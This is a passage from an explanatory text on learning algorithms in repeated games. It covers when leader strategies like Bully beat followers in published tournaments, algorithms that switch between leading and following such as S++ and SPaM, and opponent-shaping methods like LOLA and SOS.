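When customers are spread unevenly, sellers can earn very different amounts even in a stable arrangement. In one example from the Rutgers group, the three stands earn 69, 45 and 36. Two sellers may then both claim the best place and wait for the other to leave, as in Chicken. Under the group's patience model, described earlier, a seller should take a lesser place when its rivals are patient enough to fight over the best one. A seller that steps aside gives up the top payoff, but it avoids the losses from a fight and can gain customers while the other two share a place.

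After the tournament, Wunder and colleagues built a fuller version of their program that makes this choice before the first round. It takes the place with the most customers, the place with the second most, and the best reply to those two, and calculates what each would earn if the three sellers occupied all three. At least one rival will probably go for the best of these places, so the program uses an estimate of the field's patience to decide whether waiting there is worthwhile. In a re-run with all eight original entries, it scored 50.48 and the original winner scored 50.06. The researchers had been able to study how those entries played, so the result shows the value of knowing the population more than how well a new entrant would do.

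Entrants had little chance to learn about the population during the tournament. Programs had to erase their memory after each match, and sellers often settled into their places within a few rounds. Teams therefore had to build in a guess about how patient their opponents would be. The *Draft Rules of the Tournament* (2012) proposed letting programs keep their memory for about 180,000 rounds, and allowed them to collude if they could work out how.

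Guessing well in one tournament did not ensure success in the next. The 2011 entry by Archie Chapman, one of EA2's designers, finished seventh with a score of 45.94. Chapman concluded from these results, in *Winning, and losing, the Lemonade Stand Game*, that a model of the opponents needs to predict them accurately, and that a simple rule can do this as well as a more realistic model.

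## How have leaders fared in tournaments of two-player games?

Bully has finished anywhere from first to tenth in tournaments of two-player games, depending on the games, the other entrants and the scoring. *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games* (Airiau, Saha and Sen, 2007) ranked it fifth of nine entrants. *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games* (Bouzy and Métivier, 2010) ranked it seventh of twelve in the main experiment. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) ranked it joint first of 25 on average payoff in the longest matches. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2014) tested a similar leader called Determined, which works out the Nash equilibria of the stage game, picks the one that gives it the highest payoff and plays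 its part in every round.

| Study | Entrants | Games | Rounds per match | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airiau and colleagues | 9 | 57 games with two actions each | 1,000 | Average payoff, self-play included |
| Bouzy and Métivier | 12 | Random games, mostly with three actions each | Mostly 100,000 | Order of elimination |
| Zawadzki and colleagues | 11 | 600 games of 13 kinds, with 2 to 10 actions each | 100,000 | Average payoff in the last 10,000 rounds, self-play included |
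| Crandall and colleagues | 25 | 144 types of game with two actions each | 100, 1,000 or 50,000 | Six different measures |

### What two Bullies earn

Airiau and colleagues published the average payoff for every pair of entrants, including two Bullies, so we can work out how much payoff leaders lose when they clash over a wide range of games. In each game, the players rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4, and the ranks serve as payoffs. The researchers left out games in which both players have the same favourite outcome.

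Four entrants matter most here. FP (fictitious play) best-responds to the opponent's average past play, BR best-responds to the opponent's last action, and BRFP best-responds to FP. Saby assumes that its opponent reacts to Saby's previous action.

Bully earned 3.116 a round against FP, Saby and BR. Against a copy of itself it earned 2.696, its worst result against any of the nine opponents and less than the 2.888 it earned against one that played at random. In the table, these figures are used in the break-even formula, where $LF$ is a leader's payoff against a follower and the other terms are named the same way.

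| Learner | LF | FF | FL | LL | Leading pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR | 3.116 | 2.901 | 3.081 | 2.696 | 36% |
| FP | 3.116 | 2.950 | 3.081 | 2.696 | 30% |
| Saby | 3.116 | 2.986 | 3.080 | 2.696 | 25% |
| BRFP | 2.871 | 2.906 | 2.797 | 2.696 | Never |

All these shares are well below the two thirds we found for Chicken with memoryless learners. Over the 57 games, a Bully gains less from a follower than it does in Chicken, and it loses more than twice as much by meeting another Bully as it gains by meeting an FP.

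Bullies must hurt each other in some games with a single equilibrium, as well as in games like Chicken, where two players can hold out for different equilibria. Against a Bully, FP earned 0.385 more per round than a second Bully did, which adds up to about 22 points over the 57 games. Only six of those games have more than one equilibrium, and because payoffs run from 1 to 4, they could account for 18 points at most. Bullies can hurt each other in the other games because Bully is willing to play an action that isn't a best response, and that action may give a low payoff if the other player doesn't adapt.

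Followers did surprisingly well against leaders. FP earned 3.081 against Bully but only 2.950 against another FP. Over these 57 games, both players tended to gain when Bully led, unlike in Chicken, where Bully gains only what its follower loses. A likely reason is that in nine of the games the only equilibrium requires both players to randomise. In such a game, two followers can keep changing their actions in response to each other indefinitely, but a Bully gives a follower one fixed action to respond to. In a population of FPs and Bullies, the two types would earn the same when 30 percent were Bullies, with both averaging 2.99, compared with 2.95 for FPs in a population without Bullies.

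### Who enters, and whether self-play counts

FP won the tournament with 3.014. Bully came fifth with 2.939, but its score includes the match against its own copy. The table shows how the order of four entrants changes when we recalculate the averages from the published payoffs, with ranks in the whole field in brackets.

| Entrant | All nine, with self-play | All nine, without self-play | FP, Saby, BR and one Bully | FP, Saby, BR and two Bullies |
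|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 3.01 (1) | 3.02 (1) | 3.02 (4) | 3.03 (3) |
| Saby | 3.00 (2) | 3.01 (2) | 3.07 (2) | 3.07 (1) |
| BR | 2.95 (3) | 2.96 (4) | 3.03 (3) | 3.04 (2) |
| Bully | 2.94 (5) | 2.97 (3) | 3.12 (1) | 3.01 (last) |

Leaving out self-play lifts Bully from fifth to third. In the last two columns, which also leave out self-play, Bully comes first when it is the only leader among three learners. When a second Bully enters, both finish last. The learners' scores hardly change, so Bully's fall from first to last comes almost entirely from the match between the two Bullies.

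Most of these tournaments enter one copy of each algorithm, so a leader plays against itself in only one match, or none if self-play doesn't count. This design can show whether a lone leader would do well in a varied field. But a designer who expects many others to build leaders also needs the payoffs between leaders, and few of these figures have been published. Bouzy and Métivier give no figure for Bully against itself. Zawadzki and colleagues chart the result for two Determined players but don't give the number.

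### When players copy whoever does well

Airiau and colleagues also simulated populations of 10,000 players who repeatedly switched to more successful algorithms. They drew each score at random around the averages in their payoff table rather than replaying the matches, so the simulations show how those payoffs would change the mix of algorithms in a population but don't test the payoffs.

In one set of runs, the population began with the simpler algorithms, FP and Saby. Without Bully, it ended as a mixture of Saby and BR. When the researchers added a few Bullies at the start, the final mixture also included Bully. The payoff table implies that the three types earn the same when about 70 percent of players use Saby, 25 percent Bully and 5 percent BR.

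Bully died out when BRFP was also present. The researchers started these runs with 1 percent each of Bully, BRFP and Saby, and divided the rest equally among simpler algorithms. At first, Bully spread about as fast as Saby. As Bullies became more common, they met each other more often, while the FP and BR players they profited from became rarer. BRFP, which yields less to Bully than other learners do, then spread, and the final mixture was 58 percent BRFP, 22 percent FP and 20 percent Saby.

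Bully lost narrowly. The published payoffs imply that a lone Bully in the final mixture would average 2.974, compared with 2.979 for the other players. When the researchers had 1 percent of players choose an algorithm at random, no algorithm died out, and Bully kept a larger share of players than any other algorithm that had previously died out.

### Which games the organisers choose

Bouzy and Métivier ran separate tournaments for three classes of game. In cooperative games, the two players always get the same payoff. In competitive games, one player's gain is the other's loss. In general games, the two players' payoffs are unrelated and drawn at random between −9 and 9. After each game, the organisers could remove the worst player and delete all scores others had earned against it, continuing until one player was left.

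| Class of game | Bully's rank among 12 | Games played before elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3 | 5,847 |
| General | 7 | 145 |
| Competitive | 10 | 3 |

In a cooperative game, Bully aims for the outcome that is best for both players, and a follower does best by going along. If only one outcome is best, two Bullies don't clash, because both aim for it. In a competitive game, the follower's best response is whatever hurts Bully most, so Bully picks the single action with the least bad worst case and repeats it every round. A player that randomises can usually guarantee itself more, and the entrant that did so came third.

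The choice of games may also help explain why Bully did better in the tournament by Crandall and colleagues than in the one by Airiau and colleagues. A quarter of the 144 types of game have a shared favourite outcome, and Airiau and colleagues left these out. In these games Bully aims for the shared favourite, so two Bullies reach it immediately and both get the highest payoff. Adding such games to a tournament can raise the break-even share but never lower it, because a leader loses nothing by meeting another leader in them.

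Compatible targets were common in the games Zawadzki and colleagues used, too. In 58.5 percent of them, the stage game had a single equilibrium, so two Determined players would both aim for it. In the rest, each player could insist on a different equilibrium. Determined earned less on average against its own copy than against other opponents, but that average includes the majority of games, in which the two copies could not clash.

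To find out which algorithm a designer should choose, Zawadzki and colleagues treated the choice as a game in which each designer picks one of the 11 algorithms and the payoffs are the average scores from the tournament. They resampled their data 10,000 times to see which pairs of choices were equilibria. In 90.2 percent of the samples, the only such pair was Q-learning against Q-learning. In the other 9.8 percent, one designer chose Determined, which led, and the other chose Q-learning, which followed.

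The tournament supports leading less strongly than Littman and Stone's experiments did. Q-learning had the highest average score, 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did better in self-play than any other entrant. A leader has little to gain when two followers already do well together, and Determined's score against Q-learning was not reliably different from Q-learning's score against itself. In the break-even formula, $LF - FF$ was close to zero, and so was the share of leaders below which leading did better than following.

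Yet when Zawadzki and colleagues analysed each of the 13 kinds of game separately, both players using Determined was an equilibrium in seven of them, and both using Q-learning was an equilibrium in four. A designer facing a leader in one of those seven kinds could do no better than lead too. Results therefore differ greatly between games, and a designer who knows which kind of game is coming should probably ignore the overall average.

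### Long matches and bad opponents

Crandall and colleagues ranked their 25 algorithms, including Bully and a generalised version of Godfather, on six measures in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The table shows the ranks on four of those measures, listed from the shortest matches to the longest.

| Measure | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff over all partners | 3, 2, 1 | 11, 14, 22 |
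| Share of partners against which it earned the most | 3, 2, 1 | 11, 15, 20 |
| Lowest relative score against any partner | 7, 13, 20 | 11, 16, 23 |
| Use in an evolving population | 7, 3, 2 | 8, 8, 22 |

In the longest matches, Bully was the best choice against more partners than any other algorithm, but it ranked near the bottom when algorithms were judged by their single worst result. We would expect this of a leader that does well against followers and badly against other leaders, but the ranks don't identify the partner that caused the worst result. Determined had a similar record in the tournament by Zawadzki and colleagues, where it was among the best replies to six of the 11 algorithms, though not to itself.

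Only S++, which can switch between leading and following, ranked first or second on all six measures at all three lengths.

Godfather's low ranks are more surprising, because two Godfathers do well together in Chicken. Crandall and colleagues argue that Godfather and similar strategies do poorly in long matches because they don't adapt. The earlier examples suggest more specific causes. Learners without memory often fail to respond to Godfather's threat, and Godfather never stops punishing a Bully. In a tournament with one copy of each entrant, Godfather also meets few strategies like itself.

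A generalised Tit for Tat did even worse in the tournament by Airiau and colleagues, where it came eighth and beat only the random player. That version copies the opponent's last action, which punishes defection and rewards cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In most other games, the same action can mean something different for each player, so copying it doesn't have this effect. The result is therefore weak evidence about Godfather, which chooses its punishment from the payoffs.

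Results differ on whether long matches favour leaders. When Crandall and colleagues lengthened the matches, Bully rose from third to joint first in average payoff, while FP fell from second to fourteenth. In Bouzy and Métivier's experiments, Bully and the other players that never adapt ranked highest in the shortest matches, of 100 rounds, but by 3 million rounds Bully was ninth of twelve.

Longer matches affect a leader's rank in two opposing ways. They give slow followers time to yield, which raises the leader's payoff. They also let learners do better against each other and against weak opponents, which can move them ahead of the leader even if its payoff doesn't fall. Which effect is larger depends on the learners in the field. Bully dropped to ninth when Bouzy and Métivier entered learners that gradually forgot old rounds, and to tenth when they entered learners that also remembered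 both players' last actions.

A leader's rank also depends on how the tournament treats weak entrants. When Bouzy and Métivier re-ranked the players by successive elimination, using the same 3-million-round matches, Bully rose from ninth to seventh. Learners probably earned a lot from the weak players that this procedure removed first, because they, unlike Bully, can adapt to an opponent's mistakes.

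### Winning matches without winning the tournament

In the tournament by Airiau and colleagues, Bully scored at least as much as its opponent in every pairing but finished fifth. Its opponents earned nearly as much as Bully when they played it, and several earned more in other matches. Tit for Tat, by contrast, can never outscore its opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma match, because it defects only after the other player has defected, but it had the highest average payoff in both of Axelrod's tournaments.

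Extortioners show the difference most clearly, because an extortioner's payoff never falls below its opponent's in a long match. Suppose an extortioner with a factor of 3, a player that always cooperates and two copies of Tit for Tat each play the other three. The payoffs worked out earlier give these results.

| Entrant | Against the extortioner | Against the cooperator | Against each Tit for Tat | Average |
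|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1.91 | – | 3 | 2.64 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Extortioner | – | 3.73 | 1 | 1.91 |

The extortioner outscores the cooperator, and every other match is a tie. Yet the extortioner finishes last on total points, and the cooperator finishes first. If the organisers counted victories instead of points, the extortioner would win. Stewart and Plotkin describe the same pattern on a larger scale. Extortion does very well head to head but poorly in large evolving populations, where generous strategies replace it.

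Extortioners can be hard to identify in a large tournament, since a program may use a long memory or change its behaviour during a match. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2019) proposes a test that uses only the record of play and applies it to a tournament of 204 strategies. For each match, the test estimates how often a player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, then measures how far these four frequencies are from those of the nearest extortionate strategy. Because each match is tested separately, the same program can count as an extortioner against one opponent and not against another, much as a program can lead one opponent and follow another.

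Designers who know the field in advance do not have to choose by hand between leading and following. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents by repeatedly varying each strategy and keeping the changes that scored well. Every trained strategy won standard tournaments against the whole collection. Because the strategies had trained against these same opponents, their success shows how much a designer can gain by knowing the field, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do against new opponents or in a field with many copies of themselves.

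## Can one algorithm lead followers and still give way to another leader?

A designer who doesn't know which opponents an algorithm will face has to build one that decides during each match whether to lead or follow. Littman and Stone suggested mixing the two roles according to how the opponent behaves, as human bidders do in spectrum auctions when they make threats and also respond to other bidders' threats. The hardest opponent for such an algorithm is often a copy of itself, because whatever makes one copy lead makes the other lead too.

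### Teaching first and following if that fails

Knobbout and Vreeswijk's algorithm starts as a version of Bully. If the other player has several equally good responses, this version assumes the one that is worst for the leader. The resulting payoff $V$ is what it can expect from any opponent that best-responds. It repeats the same action in round $t$ as long as

$$t < T \quad \text{or} \quad \text{average payoff so far} \ge V - \varepsilon.$$

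$T$ is the length of a trial period and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Once neither condition holds, the algorithm switches to following permanently. The designer sets $T$ by guessing how fast opponents learn and deciding how much risk of giving up on a real follower to accept. Knobbout and Vreeswijk call this risk a "measure of stubbornness", and a lower risk requires a longer trial.

It uses an existing algorithm, AWESOME, to follow. AWESOME computes an equilibrium of the stage game in advance and plays its part as long as the other player's actions fit that equilibrium. If they don't, it treats the other player as repeating a fixed mix of actions and best-responds to that mix. If the actions don't fit a fixed mix either, it starts again.

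Knobbout and Vreeswijk call an algorithm self-teachable if its teaching part does as well as possible against its following part, and the reverse. Theirs qualifies because AWESOME learns to best-respond to a constant action, which is all that the teaching part plays. They prove that two copies end up in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game by going through three cases:

1. Both copies keep teaching. They do so only if each is getting close to $V$, and if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, this means that their targets are compatible.
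2. One copy teaches and the other follows. Each is then best-responding to the other.
3. Both copies switch to following. AWESOME converges to an equilibrium when it plays itself.

In Battle of the Sexes, two copies with the same settings reach the third case. Each plays its own favourite, which would give it 3 a round if the other followed, so both get 0 until they switch to AWESOME at round $T$. If both copies of AWESOME have computed the same equilibrium, such as both choosing A, they play it immediately, and one gets 3 while the other gets 1. But the proof also allows them to play the equilibrium in which each chooses its own favourite with probability ¾, which gives each player only the security level of 0.75.

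A copy with a longer trial than the other may still fail to win, because its average includes the rounds in which it got 0. Suppose the first copy switches after $T_1$ rounds and gives way immediately. When the second copy's trial ends after $T_2$ rounds, its average is $3(1 - T_1/T_2)$, and it keeps teaching only if $T_2 \ge 3T_1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, its trial must be at least ten times as long as the first copy's. Otherwise it gives up even though the other copy is already following.

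### Testing the opponent before settling on a role

An earlier algorithm avoids this problem by averaging only over recent rounds. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, also start with Bully, in a version that can randomise. After an initial period, the algorithm checks in every round whether its average over the last $H$ rounds is below what Bully should earn. If so, it switches to best-responding with probability $p$. When the test ends, it chooses how to play from then on:

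- If the opponent's mix of actions has hardly changed since the start, it best-responds to that mix.
- If the opponent has changed and Bully is earning what it should, it stays with Bully.
- In all other cases, it best-responds to the opponent's recent play.

Whenever its average later falls below the security level, it plays safe for a while.

The random switch can separate two copies. In Chicken both insist at first, until one gives way by chance. That copy then faces an opponent that never changes, so it keeps yielding. The other copy's opponent has changed, and it now earns 3.5, so it keeps insisting. For this to work, $p$ must be small compared with $1/H$, because the winner's average takes up to $H$ rounds to recover and the winner may give way in the meantime. If $p$ is 1 percent and $H$ is 10, the chance that the winner gives way before its average recovers is at most about one in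 ten.

Powers and Shoham required two copies of an algorithm to each do at least as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. In Battle of the Sexes, this rules out the equilibrium that gives each copy 0.75, but still allows one copy to get 3 in every round while the other gets 1.

In matches of 200,000 rounds on a large collection of games, the algorithm earned more against every opponent except its own copy than any other algorithm did. In self-play it came a close second to Hyper-Q, a learner that sometimes found outcomes with a higher total payoff, while two versions of Bully finished near the bottom.

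### Keeping an account of guilt

*Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) introduced SPaM, an algorithm that combines teaching and following in every round. SPaM gives each action a teaching score, which measures how well the action encourages the other player to play its part of a target outcome, and a following score, which estimates SPaM's own payoff from the action. Among the actions with a teaching score of at least zero, it normally picks the one with the highest following score. So if several actions would punish the other player enough, SPaM normally picks the one with the highest estimated payoff for itself.

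SPaM decides when to punish by tracking guilt. A player becomes guilty if it gains by departing from the target while the other player is innocent, and its guilt equals the gain plus a small amount. Departing from the target to punish a guilty player creates no guilt. A guilty player reduces its guilt by playing its part of the target while it is being punished. SPaM tracks its own guilt as well as the other player's, so it can detect when it is being punished for its own departure.

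This prevents the mutual retaliation that a single mistake starts between two Godfathers. Suppose two copies of SPaM are yielding to each other in Chicken and one insists by accident. It gets 3.5 instead of 3, so its guilt is slightly over 0.5. In the next round the other copy insists and the first yields. The first copy gets 1.5, which is 1.5 below the target payoff and more than enough to cancel its guilt. Both then go back to yielding.

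Crandall and Goodrich tested SPaM in games where 5 percent of actions were the opposite of what the player intended. SPaM averaged close to the payoff for mutual cooperation in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, whether it played a copy of itself or either of two followers.

SPaM does much worse against a player that can't be taught. In Chicken, Bully never stops being guilty, so SPaM insists in most rounds and both players usually get a payoff of 1. Crandall and Goodrich considered making SPaM follow more often when teaching failed, but found no way to do this without hurting its results against slow learners. Two copies of SPaM can also clash if several targets are equally good by SPaM's standard and each copy picks a different one.

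### Aspirations that fall with disappointing payoffs

S++ keeps many ways of leading and following available throughout a match. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, describes how it chooses among them:

1. Before the match, S++ computes a set of strategies called experts. Each leader expert aims for one target and punishes departures from it. A target is a single pair of actions or an alternation between two pairs. Follower experts go along with a target, best-respond to past play or play for the security level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four leaders and eight followers.
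2. S++ estimates each expert's potential. A leader's potential is what it would earn if the other player best-responded. An expert that goes along with a target has the target's payoff as its potential if the other player seems to be aiming for that target, and zero otherwise.
3. S++ sets its aspiration, the payoff it hopes for, to the highest potential of any expert. It then uses only experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration.
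4. After using an expert for $\tau$ rounds with an average payoff of $R$, S++ changes its aspiration $\alpha$ to

$$\lambda^{\tau}\alpha + (1-\lambda^{\tau})R, \qquad \lambda = 0.99.$$

5. If $R$ is at least as high as the aspiration, S++ keeps the expert. If not, it may pick another at random from those available.

As a copy's aspiration falls, the first experts to become available are therefore those that aim for slightly less. Suppose two copies of S++ start a match of Chicken by each demanding 3.5. While both insist, each gets 1 a round, and after $t$ rounds its aspiration is $1 + 2.5 \times 0.99^t$. This drops below 3 after 23 rounds, and each copy can then try an expert that offers 3 to both. Giving way to an insisting opponent has a potential of only 1.5, so S++ doesn't consider it until round 161. Before then, the copies have many chances to try the fair offer at the same time. When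 they do, both get 3, which meets their aspirations, so they keep using it.

This calculation leaves out some of the experts, but Crandall and colleagues saw the same pattern in 50 trials of Chicken. Two copies of S++ first tried to bully each other and then switched to fair experts. S++ learned to yield when it played Bully.

Crandall added the aspiration rule to four existing algorithms for choosing among experts, including S, from which S++ gets its name. Over ten games and 1,000 rounds, all four earned more in self-play with the rule than without it. Crandall attributes this to predictability, because the other player can adapt more easily to an algorithm that tries fewer experts early on.

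Crandall also compared S++ with algorithms that try their roles one after another, and gave all of them inaccurate information about the other player's payoffs. Those that started as Bully or Godfather and later switched to following did much worse because of the errors, while S++ was only slightly affected, probably because it has many targets to choose from and can return to one it has dropped.

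### How two copies can break the tie

These designs and the earlier models of stubbornness offer five ways for two similar leaders to stop clashing. The table gives the likely result of each in Battle of the Sexes.

| Way out | What it requires of the other player | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Random waiting times | It gives up at some point, and its random draws are independent | 3 and 1, with chance deciding who gets which |
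| Unequal patience | It has noticeably more or less patience | 3 for the more patient player, 1 for the other |
| Taking turns | It recognises the pattern and starts with the same step | 2 each |
| A shared rule for choosing the target | It knows both players' payoffs and uses the same rule | Depends on the rule |
| Signals before play | It understands the messages and keeps its word | Depends on what they agree |

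Taking turns is fairer than random waiting, which produces an unequal result, but it is harder to arrange and requires more from the other player. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2015) tested a version of S++ in a game where two players pick blocks from a shared set. The players average 25 points each if they take turns getting the best blocks, and 18 each if they play the equilibrium of a single round. Two copies of the algorithm averaged 23.3 over 500 rounds, so they must have found a good compromise fairly early.

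Signals can speed up agreement. Crandall and colleagues extended S++ into S#, which sends messages about its plans before each round. It also considers only experts that fit the other player's latest proposal. If none of these meets its aspiration, it ignores the proposal, so proposals alone can't make it accept a bad deal.

In an experiment with 66 people and three games, including Chicken, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Many participants broke off cooperation that was already working, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizable share broke at least one promise. S# usually did what it had announced. A message from an unknown program is less informative, since any player in Chicken can announce that it won't give way.

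### The cost of being known to give way

If an algorithm settles quickly with its own copy, other players may learn that they only need to hold out briefly. For example, a simple player in Battle of the Sexes could start with its favourite action, change its action with probability $p$ after every mismatch, and stop changing once the two players match.

| Chance of changing after a mismatch | Average clash with its own copy | Average clash with Bully |
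|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 10% | 5.6 rounds | 10 rounds |
| 1% | 50.5 rounds | 100 rounds |

With $p$ at 50 percent, two copies lose very little against each other, but Bully gets its way for the rest of the match after only two rounds on average. With a lower $p$, an opponent that could give way loses more by holding out, but every clash lasts longer, including those with real Bullies, which never give way.

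Setting $\lambda$ in S++ involves the same choice. In the Chicken example, an opponent that accepts the fair offer gets 3 a round from about round 23. One that holds out gets 1 a round until about round 160 and 3.5 after that, so holding out earns a higher total only if the match lasts more than about 700 rounds. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.999 increases that minimum length to about 7,000 rounds. But two copies of S++ would then clash for more than 220 rounds before either could make a fair offer, and S++ would need about 1,600 rounds to give way to a real Bully.

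Powers and Shoham's results show that there is an incentive to hold out. Their algorithm always yielded to Bully, and Bully earned more against it than a second copy of the algorithm did. Like Zawadzki and colleagues, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* treats the choice of algorithm as a game between designers, and it calls a Nash equilibrium of this game a "learning equilibrium". Going by the average scores, two designers who both deploy Powers and Shoham's algorithm are not in a learning equilibrium, because either would gain by switching to Bully. If both switched, they would do badly, so the choice of algorithm is a game of Chicken.

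Littman and Stone noticed that in Chicken "there is an incentive to act stupid", since a player that seems unable to learn will make the other back down. They expected two clever players to put off learning as long as possible. Refusing to give way works best when the other side has little time to hold out. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) describes a theorem about a very patient player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. If the patient player always takes the Stackelberg action, its opponents come to expect this and best-respond, so it earns the leader's payoff, which is not guaranteed when two long-lived leaders meet.

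Knobbout and Vreeswijk called convergence in self-play "the least of our worries", because a teacher mainly needs to detect whether its opponent is a follower. This makes sense for a designer who expects the algorithm to meet few other leaders. In Battle of the Sexes, two copies that settle on one player's favourite outcome average 2 points a round, instead of the 0 they would get by clashing forever. Settling therefore adds only 0.04 points to the algorithm's overall average if one opponent in 50 is a copy, but a full point if half of them are.

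Littman and Stone's advice to mix the roles is better when many opponents may be leaders, or when a successful algorithm is likely to be copied. Crandall's evolutionary simulations show how much an algorithm's payoff against its own copy can matter when algorithms are copied. In a game about sharing a limited electricity supply, an algorithm called CFR had the second-highest average payoff against the whole field. But two copies of CFR earned only 17.6 each, compared with 32.2 each for two copies of the S++ version. When matches were long, few players in the evolving population used CFR. FolkEgal, which resembles Godfather, averaged less than CFR against the whole field but earned 33.3 against its own copy. It was widely used in the evolving population, where the weak opponents it handled badly soon disappeared.

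## What happens when two learning agents each try to steer the other's learning?

The leaders described so far rely on the other player to adapt to their actions. A learning agent can go further and try to influence how the other player learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. If the agent can predict how its opponent will update its strategy, it can play so that the update benefits itself. A shaper facing an ordinary learner is like a leader facing a follower. When two shapers meet, each relies on the other to adapt, and the results have ranged from almost constant crashes in Chicken to nearly full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

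### Anticipating the other player's next step

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known shaping method. Each agent's strategy is a list of numbers called parameters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five parameters set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The two agents' parameters are $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$, and their expected total payoffs are $V^1$ and $V^2$. An ordinary learner, which this literature calls naive, treats the other agent's parameters as fixed and moves its own a small step in the direction that raises its payoff fastest.

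LOLA looks one step ahead. Agent 1 tries to maximise its payoff after agent 2's next update, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, and predicts that update as $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 V^2$. Here $\nabla_2$ is the gradient, or rate of change, with respect to agent 2's parameters, and $\eta$ is the look-ahead rate, the size of the step that agent 1 expects. Simplifying this for small steps gives the LOLA update:

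$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2.$$

The term $\delta\,\nabla_1 V^1$ is ordinary learning with step size $\delta$. The last term shapes agent 2's learning. Its factor $\nabla_2 V^1$ measures how changes in agent 2's play would affect agent 1's payoff, and $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2$ measures how agent 1's play changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. Agent 1 therefore moves toward play that makes agent 2, in pursuing its own payoff, also raise agent 1's payoff.

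The prediction is correct if agent 2 is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents meet, both predictions are wrong.

### Two riders on one tandem

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, invented a game that exposes the error. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push on their pedals with forces $x$ and $y$, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The ride is smooth if the two forces cancel out, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which each tries to make as small as possible, are

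$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

An ordinary learner that controls $x$ lowers its force when $x+y$ is above 1 and raises it when $x+y$ is below 1. Two ordinary learners therefore stop at $x+y=1$, where their losses sum to 0.

Suppose the first rider uses LOLA, and let $\alpha$ be both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate. It predicts that the other will change $y$ by $-2\alpha(x+y-1)$. If it pushes a little harder, it expects the other to ease off, which would lower its own loss. When Letcher and colleagues include this expected response, the slope of the first rider's loss becomes

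$$2\big[(1-4\alpha)(x+y) - (1-2\alpha)\big].$$

The second rider's slope is the same if it also uses LOLA, so the two stop where the bracket is zero:

$$x+y = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 4/3, and the joint loss is $2(4/3)^2 - 2(4/3) = 8/9$. At that point each agent predicts that the other is about to ease off by 0.07, but neither does. Letcher and colleagues, who describe the agents as "arrogant", ran the game 300 times and found an average loss of 4/9 per agent, as the formula implies. Their version of LOLA includes a term that Foerster and colleagues left out to focus on shaping the direction of the other agent's learning. Without it, the agents would stop at 5/4 with a joint loss of 0.625, so the error occurs with or without that term.

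The same formulas show what happens when only one rider uses LOLA.

| Pair, with $\alpha = 0.1$ | $x+y$ | Joint loss | Each agent's loss over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 1 | 0 | Settles |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | 1.125 | 0.28 | LOLA's falls by 0.05 a step, the other's rises by 0.05 |
| Two LOLA agents | 1.333 | 0.89 | Settles |

LOLA's prediction is right against an ordinary learner, which gives way a little at every step while LOLA pushes forward by the same amount. This continues without end because the forces in the game have no limit. The ordinary learner would do better by switching to LOLA, which would at least stop its losses from growing. The choice of learning method is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, because over a long enough run each agent does better with LOLA whatever the other uses, but two LOLA agents do worse than two ordinary learners.

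A higher look-ahead rate $\alpha$ makes the clash worse. When $\alpha$ is above 0.25, two LOLA agents no longer settle, and $x+y$ moves further from its fixed point at every step.

### Two attempts to correct the error

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), reduces the shaping when it conflicts with a more cautious method called LookAhead. LookAhead also predicts the other agent's next step but doesn't try to change it. Two LookAhead agents stop at $x+y=1$ in the tandem game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they mostly defect because they can't encourage each other to cooperate.

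SOS takes the LookAhead step and adds the shaping term multiplied by a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Two rules limit $p$:

- If the shaping term pulls against the LookAhead step, $p$ must be small enough for the combined step to keep pointing broadly the same way as LookAhead.
- Close to a point where ordinary learners would stop, $p$ shrinks toward zero.

Two SOS agents always reached $x+y=1$ in Letcher and colleagues' tandem runs, and they cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma as well as LOLA did. They also moved away from LOLA's stopping points when they started there. But SOS solves the problem only if both agents use it, because a LOLA agent can take advantage of an SOS agent's restraint. With the settings from those runs, an SOS agent facing a LOLA agent would keep easing off by 0.016 a step, compared with 0.025 for an ordinary learner.

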